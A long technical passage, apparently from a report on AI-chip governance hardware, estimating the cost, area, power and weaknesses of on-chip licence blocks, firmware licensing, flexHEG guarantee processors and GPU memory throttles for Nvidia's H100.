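Petrie suggests mixing several types of block, so that a flaw in one type can't unlock the whole chip. One type uses AES, a standard cipher, with a secret key stored in the block. Petrie gives the area of a suitable AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process, which can't be right. That area has room for only a few dozen gates, while an AES circuit protected against leaking its key takes several thousand. An AES block would therefore be smaller than a public-key block, but not by a large factor.

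Another type of block uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, the owner might know half the bits. Petrie calculates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year at one guess a second.

An owner could probably do it much faster. If restarting the block produces a new request, the owner can keep restarting it until a request consists mostly of known bits. At one request per second, it should take about two hours to get a request with no more than 12 unknown bits. Trying all 4,096 combinations of those bits would take about another hour.

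### What the transistor count leaves out

Petrie estimated the 0.5% without synthesis, layout or power measurements. Petrie calls it a share of the die's area, but the calculation gives a share of its transistors. At the H100's average density, those 400 million transistors would take 4 square millimetres. The real area could easily be twice that, because each block needs its own wiring and Wenger and Hutter's design uses a small memory, which takes more area per bit than a large one.

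The wires that carry licences should add little to the chip's cost. Blocks spaced evenly across the die would be about 0.3 millimetres apart, so a single wire linking them all would be about 3 metres long. Each signature is 64 bytes, so the chip has to deliver 640 KB to its blocks, which takes a twentieth of a second at 100 million bits a second. A break in a single chain would cut off every block beyond it, so designers would probably use many short chains. They could also lay out about 70 blocks in one core and reuse that layout in all 144 cores.

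Timing is harder to judge. The "permit" signal changes only a few times a day, so it can travel slowly. But the data it controls has to pass through an extra layer of gates, which may not fit into a pipeline stage that already uses the whole clock cycle. Petrie would put the blocks in stages with time to spare, but also wants every path through the chip to pass through several blocks, since an owner could otherwise write programs that use only the uncovered paths. Only an actual layout can show whether enough stages have time to spare.

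Part of the chip has to work without a licence, because the chip must still collect 10,000 random numbers and send them out when all the allowances are 0. The small processor that does this, its link to the outside and the wires to the blocks can't depend on any block. The blocks don't trust anything these parts send, so the parts need less protection.

Factory testing needs similar exceptions. Test machines usually write to a chip's flip-flops through special wires and read the results. Someone could use the same wires to set an allowance to any number, so the manufacturer would have to permanently disconnect them from the blocks after testing. The factory would also need 10,000 fresh licences for each chip while testing it.

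With so many blocks, each one has to be extremely reliable. If a fault in any block makes a chip unsellable, and each block has a probability q of being faulty, the proportion of chips lost is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰:

| Probability that a block is faulty | Chips lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% |

Ordinary manufacturing defects would probably cause losses near the bottom of this table. At one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, about 0.4% of chips would have a defect in a 40,000-transistor block. Many of these chips would still be usable, because Nvidia already sells the H100 with 12 of its 144 cores switched off.

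Faults that appear later would be a bigger problem. Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster for Llama 3 would have 160 million blocks. If one block in a million failed each year, parts of about 160 GPUs would stop working annually. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers use for other repeated circuits to keep the risk low.

### Billions of licences a day

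The design would require a large operation outside the chip. In a footnote, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, or 2 billion licences a day. With the 10,000 blocks used for the area estimate, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion a day, or about 230,000 a second. (The footnote's five-year total of 36 trillion is ten times what its own inputs give, but it is correct for 10,000 blocks.)

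Ordinary servers could produce that many signatures, but Petrie wants the private keys kept in specialised security hardware, which is usually slower. The issuer would also need spare capacity for restarts, since a chip loses its allowances when it loses power. After a power cut, a 16,000-GPU cluster would need 160 million licences at once. An issuer with just enough capacity for the average load would take about 12 minutes to sign them, and could not serve anyone else during that time.

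Longer licences would reduce the load on the issuer but make the off-switch slower. If licences lasted three days, the issuer would sign 3.3 billion a day, but a chip could run for up to three days after the issuer stopped signing them. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate users.

A designer could reduce the number of signatures without this delay. The issuer would combine a chip's 10,000 random numbers into one short value, using a tree of hashes (short digital fingerprints), and sign only that value. Each block would confirm that its number was in the tree by computing about 14 hashes. A million chips would need only 2 million signatures a day, but every block would need a hashing circuit. One checking processor for the whole chip would avoid the problem but lose the protection of many separate blocks.

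Data centres with no outside connection would need a way to send out the random numbers. Petrie puts the output at about 10 KB, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks produce 160 KB. A 16,000-GPU cluster would send out about 5 GB a day. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so chips with a hidden flaw could leak secrets disguised as random numbers. At 5 GB a day, they could leak the weights of a model as large as Llama 3 405B (about 810 GB in 16-bit format) in about five months.

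### Licensing through firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier proposed a version that adds no transistors. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs when the chip starts. One licence covers the whole chip and contains the chip's identity, a licence number and a number of clock ticks. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ ticks, or about six days at 1.8 GHz. The firmware accepts a licence if:

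- it names this chip
- its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used
- its allowance is reasonable, for example not negative
- the regulator's signature is valid

The firmware then counts clock ticks and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A million chips running all the time would need only about 160,000 six-day licences a day.

The H100 seems to have the necessary security features. It won't start with firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, and it can block older versions that lack the licence check. Petrie estimated that a robust version of the check would take about six months to develop and could reach already-sold chips within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware.

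The chip's permanent memory could seriously limit this design. To stop an owner from reusing licences, the chip has to record each one in memory that can't be rewritten. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days to cover five years. Powering off the chip also wastes the rest of its current licence, so the owner could restart it at most 100 times. A chip could instead request new permission with a random number each time it starts, as the later hardware blocks do.

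Firmware also creates a single point of failure. If Nvidia signed one version with a flaw in the licence check, an owner could run that version indefinitely on any chip that hadn't received a later update. Petrie's hardware blocks avoid this weakness, but a flaw in their circuits would be permanent.

### The dispute over off-switches

Nvidia opposes any hardware that would let someone else turn off its chips. In mid-2025, China's cyber regulator questioned the company over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). In August, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that they never should. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches a gift to hackers and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and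 notes that medical scanners and air-traffic radar use Nvidia GPUs.

The statement compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor damaged users' trust.

Petrie's design differs in some ways from the controls Nvidia describes. Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge, but an owner of Petrie's chip would know about the licences and have to request them. The blocks do not need a secret algorithm, and the scheme could be limited to data-centre accelerators, which would leave out scanners and radar.

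Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Ten thousand blocks may be physically separate, but they could all accept licences signed with the same private key. Anyone who stole that key could license every chip that relies on it. If the issuer lost it, those chips would stop permanently. Nobody could replace the matching public key after manufacture, because it is wired into the chip.

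Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. Requiring several approvals would add few transistors, since a block could check the signatures one after another with the same circuit. It would make theft harder, but it would also let more parties veto a licence. Requiring only two of three signatures reduces that risk.

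Supporters value off-switches because governments could use them after the chips have been sold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe licensing as a "controllable pause button" for AI development, but warn that licences could be forged. Petrie argues that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Chinese companies are the obvious example, but China's regulator objected to the mere suspicion that chips could be shut down remotely, so Chinese buyers may not want them.

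It is possible to support chip tracking and oppose kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the tracking bill of the same name, but agrees with Nvidia that chips should have no kill switches. It claims that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only states that the bill doesn't require them.

In 2025 Nvidia defended optional software under the user's control, but it has since decided to make its tracking tool compulsory for some overseas cloud companies. The tool reports a chip's identity and location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia has not announced any plan to make chips depend on a licence.

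Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A firmware check might be enough to comply with it.

### An estimate for the H100

The last column assumes 20,000 gate equivalents for each signature circuit. The area ranges assume densities from the H100's average down to half that. The delay assumes that the chipmaker keeps the die the same size and that speed falls in proportion to the area the blocks take up.

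| | Firmware licensing | 10,000 blocks, Petrie's count | 10,000 blocks, 256-bit signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added transistors | None | 400 million | 850 million |
| Transistor overhead | None | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Area overhead | None | 0.5 to 1% | 1.1 to 2.1% |
| Power for allowance counters | Negligible | about 3 W | about 3 W |
| Licences per chip | One every 6 days | 20,000 a day | 20,000 a day |
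| Delay at g = 1.4, from area | None | 0.2 to 0.4 months | 0.4 to 0.7 months |

The blocks need no tags, so they take no HBM and add no memory traffic. They would make up a smaller share of a larger chip's transistors. The same 10,000 blocks would add 0.12 to 0.25% to the transistor count of Nvidia's Rubin, or up to 0.4% if the number of blocks grew with the number of cores.

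## One guarantee processor at the edge of the chip

A designer can put one small processor where data enters and leaves a chip, instead of spreading thousands of licence-checking blocks across it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" checks what the accelerator does, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

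The guarantee processor is a fixed term in the cost formula only while the accelerator's data traffic stays the same, and Nvidia's Rubin has about seven times the memory bandwidth of the H100.

### What the guarantee processor does

Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Guarantee processors in each country's data centres would add up the operations used to train each model and sign a statement such as "fewer than 10²⁶". The other government could check the signature without learning the exact number or anything else about the model. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so both governments could inspect it for hidden functions.

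The processor can enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by not passing on data that would take a training run over the limit. The rules are in its firmware, which it replaces only if enough parties on a fixed list have signed the new version. An owner could try to avoid a new rule by not installing the new firmware, so the processor might block the accelerator unless it receives an update every three months.

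If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit erases the keys. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

David Dalrymple's original idea was stricter. The chip would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, without reporting to anyone, and the rules would limit what later updates could add. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably can't achieve this. The chip can't observe a user's intentions. Governments wouldn't trust untested hardware without occasional inspections, and inspectors need to know where the chips are. Limiting future updates would require a precise definition of a "backdoor", enforced by firmware that nobody could correct later.

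### Observing the data or controlling its path

A guarantee processor that only observes can plug into a spare PCIe slot, the standard connection between a server's components. There, it can read the accelerator's HBM through direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without help from the CPU. It could also measure power use, as an existing prototype does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that a sophisticated owner might falsify these readings, because the data passes through several other components first. A processor that only observes also can't prevent a violation, though it can report one.

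An "interlock" avoids both problems because it is the only path into and out of the accelerator. It can block data, and it doesn't rely on the accelerator to report what it sent. But it has to be as fast as the connection it controls, and designers may have to upgrade it whenever that connection gets faster. In an easier version, other hardware handles the traffic while the guarantee processor reads parts of it from a buffer.

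Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New circuits in the accelerator chip or board | Best access to data and hardest to bypass | Needs the chipmaker's help and years of preparation |
| A separate component added later | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to disconnect, so it relies on the enclosure |
| New firmware for processors already on the chip | No new hardware | The manufacturer has to sign it, and a well-timed change in voltage may defeat the signature check |
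| Software in a protected part of the CPU | Quickest to introduce | An owner can run other software without the checks |

The firmware option is plausible because each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that manage the chip. One of them can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. But outsiders would find it hard to check firmware on a chip whose design is secret.

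### Using the network card

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a version that outsiders could develop. The card connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware, handle up to 100 GB a second, and can read the accelerator's memory. Data-centre companies can also replace the cards, as Amazon does by using its own in Nvidia's racks.

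The network card misses traffic within a rack. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data through NVLink, a faster connection that bypasses the card. With 72 H100s, this matters little for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because they would need more than four years at peak speed to reach it. But 72 Rubin chips could reach it in just over a year, and fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation than training one.

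### More data than a small processor can read

A simple 64-bit processor that runs at 1 GHz and reads one word per clock tick takes in 8 GB a second, but has no time left to examine the data. The table compares this rate with those of the H100's three main data paths. The fourth column counts encryption engines that each handle 16 bytes per tick at 1.8 GHz.

| Path | Bandwidth | Share one small processor could read | Encryption engines needed | Petrie and Aarne's estimate for encryption |
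| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 0.3% | 105 | 11% |
| NVLink, to other accelerators | 900 GB/s | 0.9% | 32 | 3% |
| PCIe, to the CPU and network | 128 GB/s | 6% | 5 | 0.5% |

The last column gives a share of the H100's computing power. Petrie and Aarne also use this share as a rough guide to energy and board space. They assume encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. For HBM, that comes to 225 trillion operations a second, or 11% of the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations the H100 can perform.

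The 11% is probably too high for dedicated circuits and far too low for software. The H100 reaches 1,980 trillion operations a second only in its matrix units, which multiply and add but can't carry out the steps of a cipher. Its ordinary arithmetic units complete about 30 trillion instructions a second, so software couldn't encrypt all the HBM traffic even if each instruction operated on four bytes at once.

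A dedicated engine needs roughly a million transistors, so all 105 engines for HBM would add about 0.13% to the H100's transistor count. They would draw about 7 watts, using Dally's figure of 0.03 picojoules for a simple 8-bit operation such as an addition. Some steps of the cipher take more energy than an addition, so the actual draw could be several times higher, but it would still be a small part of the H100's 700 watts.

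Encryption doesn't have to delay the data much either. In the mode that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the engine encrypts a running count to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it can do before the data arrives, and then combines those bits with the data. The code that proves the data is authentic takes longer, so it follows the data. The receiver must either wait for the code or be ready to discard data it has already started to use.

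### Controlling traffic through keys

A guarantee processor can control access to data without reading it. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor creates a key for its accelerator's outgoing traffic and sends the key only to approved accelerators. Fast encryption engines then use the key to encrypt the traffic, so any other device that receives it can't decode it.

This means that a rule such as "no more than 1,000 accelerators may work together" adds little overhead, because the guarantee processors have to act only when a cluster starts up. But some data-centre switches add up the numbers passing through them, and these switches would need guarantee processors too. Each sender also uses a single key for all its recipients, so someone who broke into one device could read or forge traffic from every accelerator that sends to it.

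### Counting operations across a cluster

Counting operations also takes far less work than reading the data, but a simple running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs 1,000 more and returns its result, marked with the total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000 between them.

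Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for every accelerator:

1. Every accelerator is switched off and on, which clears its memory, and starts with a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor keeps track of how many operations its own accelerator performs.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor puts its full list of counts in front.
4. The receiver adds any accelerators that are new to its list. For the others, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

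In the example, A ends up with a list that shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a list for a million accelerators takes about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider that insignificant next to the gigabytes accelerators usually exchange, but the relative overhead depends on message size. The list would add 3% to a 1 GB message and double the size of a 30 MB message. A list for 16,000 accelerators would take 0.45 MB. The guarantee processor could also send only the counts that have changed, or let one device summarise a group.

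An owner could try to hide earlier work by presenting it as outside data. For example, the owner could stop a training run just below the limit, save the weights and load them into a "new" run as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve large inputs, or that the interlock accept them only after a delay. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take more than two years.

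An owner can also use the counts to prove that no secret training run took place in a data centre. If the declared workloads and idle time account for the data centre's whole capacity, no capacity was left for other work.

### Logging and sampling

Some rules depend on which operations a chip performed as well as how many. For these rules, developers could declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could keep a log and recompute random parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs 10 "kernels", or small GPU programs, each second and that describing each kernel takes 1 KB. 100,000 accelerators would therefore produce 1 GB of log entries a second, too much for every guarantee processor to keep a full copy.

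Ten kernels a second seems much too low. At peak speed, an H100 multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in 0.14 milliseconds, so it could run about 7,000 such kernels a second. Three months of uncompressed logs would then take about 57 TB per H100, instead of 78 GB. Training repeats the same steps many times, so the logs should compress well.

Bandwidth also limits how many results the guarantee processor can check. Freivalds' test takes little arithmetic, but the processor has to read all three matrices, which total about 100 MB in 16-bit format. PCIe carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, so reading them takes 1.6 milliseconds. The H100 could compute 11 more products in that time, so a guarantee processor on PCIe could check at most about one in 11, even if it used the whole connection.

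Reading snapshots of memory is slow for the same reason. The guarantee processor could hash the H100's memory at random moments and store the hashes, so an auditor could later confirm that the developer had supplied a genuine copy. Reading 80 GB over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds. Unless the program paused or left the memory unchanged during that time, the snapshot would mix old data with new.

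If the encryption hardware is too slow to authenticate all traffic, it can authenticate a secret, random selection. Every block carries something that looks like an authentication code, but only the two guarantee processors know which codes are real. If they check one block in 100, an attacker who changes one block has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but an attacker who changes 500 has less than a 1% chance. The method doesn't hide the data. A single changed block could also matter if it held an operation count, so Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate the most important blocks.

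### Confidential computing on the H100

Nvidia's GPUs already have some of these functions, because cloud customers want to keep their data secret from the company that runs the servers. Using hardware this way is called confidential computing. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at manufacture. The GPU rejects unsigned firmware, signs a report of its configuration for the CPU to check, and can encrypt its PCIe traffic.

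The encryption adds delay, and its effect should depend on how much data a program moves across PCIe. A language model that keeps its weights in HBM exchanges little data with the CPU while it answers questions, so it should lose little speed. A program that constantly loads weights from the CPU's memory would lose more.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover workloads running across several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. Ansari repeated this in April 2026 but cited the 2025 work, so the claim may be out of date. Protection for one GPU at a time would be of little use in a large training run.

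Confidential computing is also weaker against the hardware's owner than against other customers of the same cloud. Ansari notes that these systems are generally not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A series of attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier system for CPUs, read secrets through timing or caused errors by lowering the voltage. The H100's version would interfere with an observing guarantee processor, because it blocks other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

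### Protecting HBM with an integrity tree

If the protection stops at the edge of the processor die, everything that leaves the die needs encryption. Data moving between the processor and the HBM doesn't need it if the enclosure covers both, because nobody can reach the wires between them.

Encryption with authentication codes isn't enough in that case. An attacker who can write to the memory could copy an encrypted block and its code, then put both back later. The code would still match, because the chip produced it for that block. An owner could reset a stored operation count this way.

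An integrity tree detects such replays. The chip stores a short hash for each block of data, then a hash for each block of hashes, and so on, until the top level is small enough to keep on the chip. When the chip reads a block, it checks the hashes level by level up to one that never left the chip. If an attacker restores an old block, its hash no longer matches the level above.

For the H100, assume 64-byte blocks and 8-byte hashes, so that each block of hashes covers eight blocks below it:

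| Level | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Data | 80 GB |
| First level of hashes | 10 GB |
| Second level | 1.25 GB |
| Third level | 156 MB |
| Fourth level | 20 MB |
| Fifth level and above | 2.8 MB, on the chip |

The hashes occupy about 11 GB of HBM. A program that reads long stretches of memory causes about 14% more traffic, since it uses each block of hashes eight times. A scattered read can need four extra blocks, one from each level of hashes in HBM, which multiplies its traffic by five unless some are already in a cache. Every write also has to update the hashes above it.

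Larger blocks would suit AI models, which usually read weights in long stretches. One hash for every 4 KB would take only about 160 MB, but the chip would have to read all 4 KB before it could verify any of it. A designer who only needs to protect operation counts and keys could keep them in a few kilobytes of on-chip memory and do without the tree.

### What the enclosure adds

The enclosure takes no transistors from the accelerator, but it makes cooling and repairs harder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that removing 700 watts of heat from an H100-sized chip through 2 centimetres of copper would leave the chip 42°C hotter than the outside surface. Liquid cooling could instead run through the enclosure wall, but every opening would give attackers a possible way in.

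Repairs are a problem because nobody should be able to open the enclosure and close it again. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If each enclosure held 72 GPUs, the average enclosure could have had as many as 1.6 hardware problems in that time. Some of these might not need a repair, and designers could include spare GPUs. Smaller enclosures would lose fewer GPUs to each fault, but they would have to fit the hardware more closely.

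False alarms would do more harm if the enclosure responded by destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne think visible traces of tampering are enough for reporting alone, since inspectors can find them later. Seals and cameras might be enough for early versions. The enclosure must disable the chip if a rule has to hold even when a government openly breaks its agreement. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors whose enclosures have the highest US security rating. Nobody has publicly broken these, but Petrie and Aarne think a government laboratory probably could.

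### Three ways to count operations on a chip

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other ways to count operations on the chip:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands of separate blocks | An attacker has to disable many of them | No single boundary protects them |
| A guarantee processor in an enclosure | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure, with an unknown effect on performance |
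| Existing performance counters | Needs little new hardware | Chipmakers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them |

The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. Turning these counters into a meter would require a limit that the owner can't change. A 96-bit counter, a 96-bit limit and a comparison circuit in all 144 cores would take about a million transistors, or 0.001% of the chip. Protecting them from the chip's firmware would be harder. Ansari suggests using such counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties.

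Ansari rates the feasibility of all 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy on a four-level scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones are mostly administrative, such as billing records, inspections and export controls. FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and on-chip counting, which treaties would need most, are on the third level, "requires R&D", because none of them has a working prototype.

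According to Ansari, no published work addresses how much performance a chip would lose if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne's encryption estimates cover part of the question, but they are calculated from bandwidth and leave out the delay at each transfer and the time needed to inspect the data.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into all leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones came out. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between mid-2030 and late 2034 if chipmakers started in late 2026. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

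Retrofitted parts or new firmware could be ready in two to four years if they prove easy to integrate. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest data centres now under construction. Even the shorter estimate, counted from their April 2025 report, runs to April 2027.

They put the cost of an independent development programme at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years:

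| Project | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
| Log of operations, with checks | about 24 |
| Automatic checking of rules | 14 or more |

The cost of each finished unit is less clear. The 2024 report left open whether flexHEG could be secure enough without raising the price or reducing performance too much. It described work on a prototype built from standard parts for less than $5,000, most of which went on the AI processor, but that prototype wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support.

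Early funding came partly from charity. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited proposals for research on the design's feasibility (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*). Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, have since called for an open, publicly funded research programme similar to DARPA's.

### An estimate for the H100

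The low figure for the guarantee processor assumes a simple 64-bit core with 1 MB of memory. The high figure assumes the computing power of one GPU core, which Petrie and Aarne say would be useful for rechecking work. Either could be on a separate chip, but the table counts its transistors as if it were on the H100. The last column adds encryption and the integrity tree with 64-byte blocks.

| | Observer on PCIe | Interlock on NVLink and PCIe | Interlock with protected HBM |
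| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee processor | 60 to 560 million transistors | 60 to 560 million | 60 to 560 million |
| Encryption engines | None | 37 million | 160 million |
| On-chip part of the tree | None | None | 130 million |
| Transistor overhead | 0.1 to 0.7% | 0.1 to 0.7% | 0.4 to 1.1% |
| Power for encryption | None | 2 W or more | 10 W or more |
| Extra HBM | None | None | 11 GB |
| Extra memory traffic in long reads | up to 2% | None | 14% |
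| Delay at g = 1.4, from transistors | up to 0.2 months | up to 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.4 months |
| Delay at g = 1.4, from memory traffic | up to 0.8 months | None | 4.8 months |

The estimate of the observer's extra traffic is based on it reading HBM as fast as PCIe allows. Taking fewer samples would reduce that traffic. The main uncertainty about the interlock is how much it delays each transfer between accelerators. A GPU can hide some of this delay, but in a large training run thousands of chips regularly wait for each other's results, and any delay at those points slows the whole run.

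## Throttles in the GPU's memory system

A throttle deliberately slows traffic, which an interlock does only as a side effect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, 2026) describes four circuits that limit how fast a GPU can get data from its own caches. They are meant to slow a suspect AI model by degrees instead of switching off the whole chip.

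Something outside the circuits has to decide whether to apply a limit and choose one of about eight settings, because the circuits don't check anything. The three limits on the L2 cache affect every program on the chip, while the limit on shared memory can apply to selected cores.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. It processes the whole prompt at once in prefill, then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in decode. Both phases consist mainly of multiplications by the same weight matrices, but prefill uses each weight in more multiplications. In the study's two main examples, the GPU multiplies each weight by 4,096 numbers in prefill, one for each token in the prompt, and by 128 numbers in decode, one for each of the 128 requests it answers together.

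Ma and Forzani modelled the A100, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100. At the speeds Nvidia (2020) published, the A100 can perform about 200 multiply-adds in the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight from HBM. Prefill therefore keeps the matrix units busy, while decode leaves them waiting for memory.

In prefill, the cores repeatedly read the same blocks of the matrices from the L2 cache. If the cache shrinks, they have to fetch those blocks from HBM. Slow replies from memory do little harm, because each core has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits. Decode reuses little of what is in the L2 cache, so the cache's size hardly matters, but slow replies delay it because it has too little arithmetic to fill the wait.

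### How the four circuits work

The first circuit reduces the usable size of the L2 cache. The cache is divided into sets, and in the simulated A100 each set has 16 slots for blocks of data, called ways. The circuit stores a 16-bit mask for each of eight settings, and the cache can put new data only into the ways that the current mask permits. The lowest setting permits 2 of the 16 ways, or 5 MB of the 40 MB cache. Intel CPUs already use similar masks to reserve cache space for important programs.

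The second circuit adds latency by holding each request on its way to the L2 cache for up to 1,600 clock ticks. A normal L2 read on a real A100 takes about 203 to 408 ticks, according to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025).

The third circuit limits how fast the cache can send responses. A counter issues one credit every few ticks, and each response uses one credit. A response without a credit waits in a small buffer.

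The fourth circuit is in each core's shared memory, which has 32 banks that can each serve one access per tick. The circuit groups the banks and allows each group one access per tick. With four groups of eight banks, the core gets at most 4 accesses per tick instead of 32.

Engineers have already built some similar circuits. *MITTS* (Zhou and Wentzlaff, 2016) describes a memory-traffic limiter built into a 25-core chip, where it took less than 0.9% of each core's area. Wentzlaff also co-wrote the throttling study. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes a limiter that gives each part of a CPU's cache its own budget of requests and stalls any request above it. It ran on an FPGA-based simulator. Nvidia says the A100 can reserve part of its L2 cache for chosen data or divide the cache among up to seven customers, but the chip's operator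 controls those features.

### What the simulations found

Ma and Forzani used Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU tick by tick. They ran matrix multiplications from Nvidia's CUTLASS library, along with attention, in the sizes that three language models use. The table shows how much speed the two main examples lost at the deepest cut:

| Limit | Prefill | Decode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 ways cut to one eighth | 80% | 3% |
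| L2 latency raised eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 responses cut to one eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports cut to one eighth | 63% | 17% |

A program that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long.

They also tried slowing the clocks of different parts of the chip, which GPUs can already do to save power. Cutting the on-chip network's clock to one eighth reduced prefill speed by 87% and decode speed by 59%. They left clocks out of the final design because slower clocks affect all kinds of programs. They also rejected using fewer sets in the L2 cache, because this changes which set each address belongs to. In some cases, removing more sets made the slowdown smaller.

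A throttle would have to combine at least two limits, because an owner could work around a single one. As the number of requests or tokens in one multiplication rose from 128 to 4,096, added latency gradually lost its effect and the other three limits became more effective, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. If only the latency limit were active, an owner could escape much of it by answering more requests at once.

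Combined limits often do less than one might expect. Two independent limits that each halve the speed would leave a quarter of it. Most pairs left more than that, because one bottleneck hid the other. The main exception in prefill was a smaller L2 cache combined with slower HBM, since the smaller cache sends more reads to HBM. The study measures this with a score,

log(P_ab · P_base / (P_a · P_b))

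where P_a and P_b are the results with one limit, P_ab is the result with both, and P_base is the result with neither. Ma and Forzani define P as performance and treat a positive score as extra slowdown. But that reading is correct only if P is run time; with performance, the sign is reversed.

### Whole models and other programs

To estimate the effect on whole models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated run times of five main operations for DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The pattern was the same as in the two main examples. Attention in decode was much less sensitive to added L2 latency, but it took only a small share of the time. The totals leave out the smaller operations and the gaps between operations. Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, but a smaller L2 cache would probably slow training too, because it also relies on large matrix multiplications.

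The throttles generally slowed six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, much less than the language-model operations. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program. How much a throttle slows a program depends on how the program uses memory, not whether it is AI, so a scientific program that reuses as much data in the L2 cache as prefill does would presumably slow just as much.

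### How quickly the limits take effect

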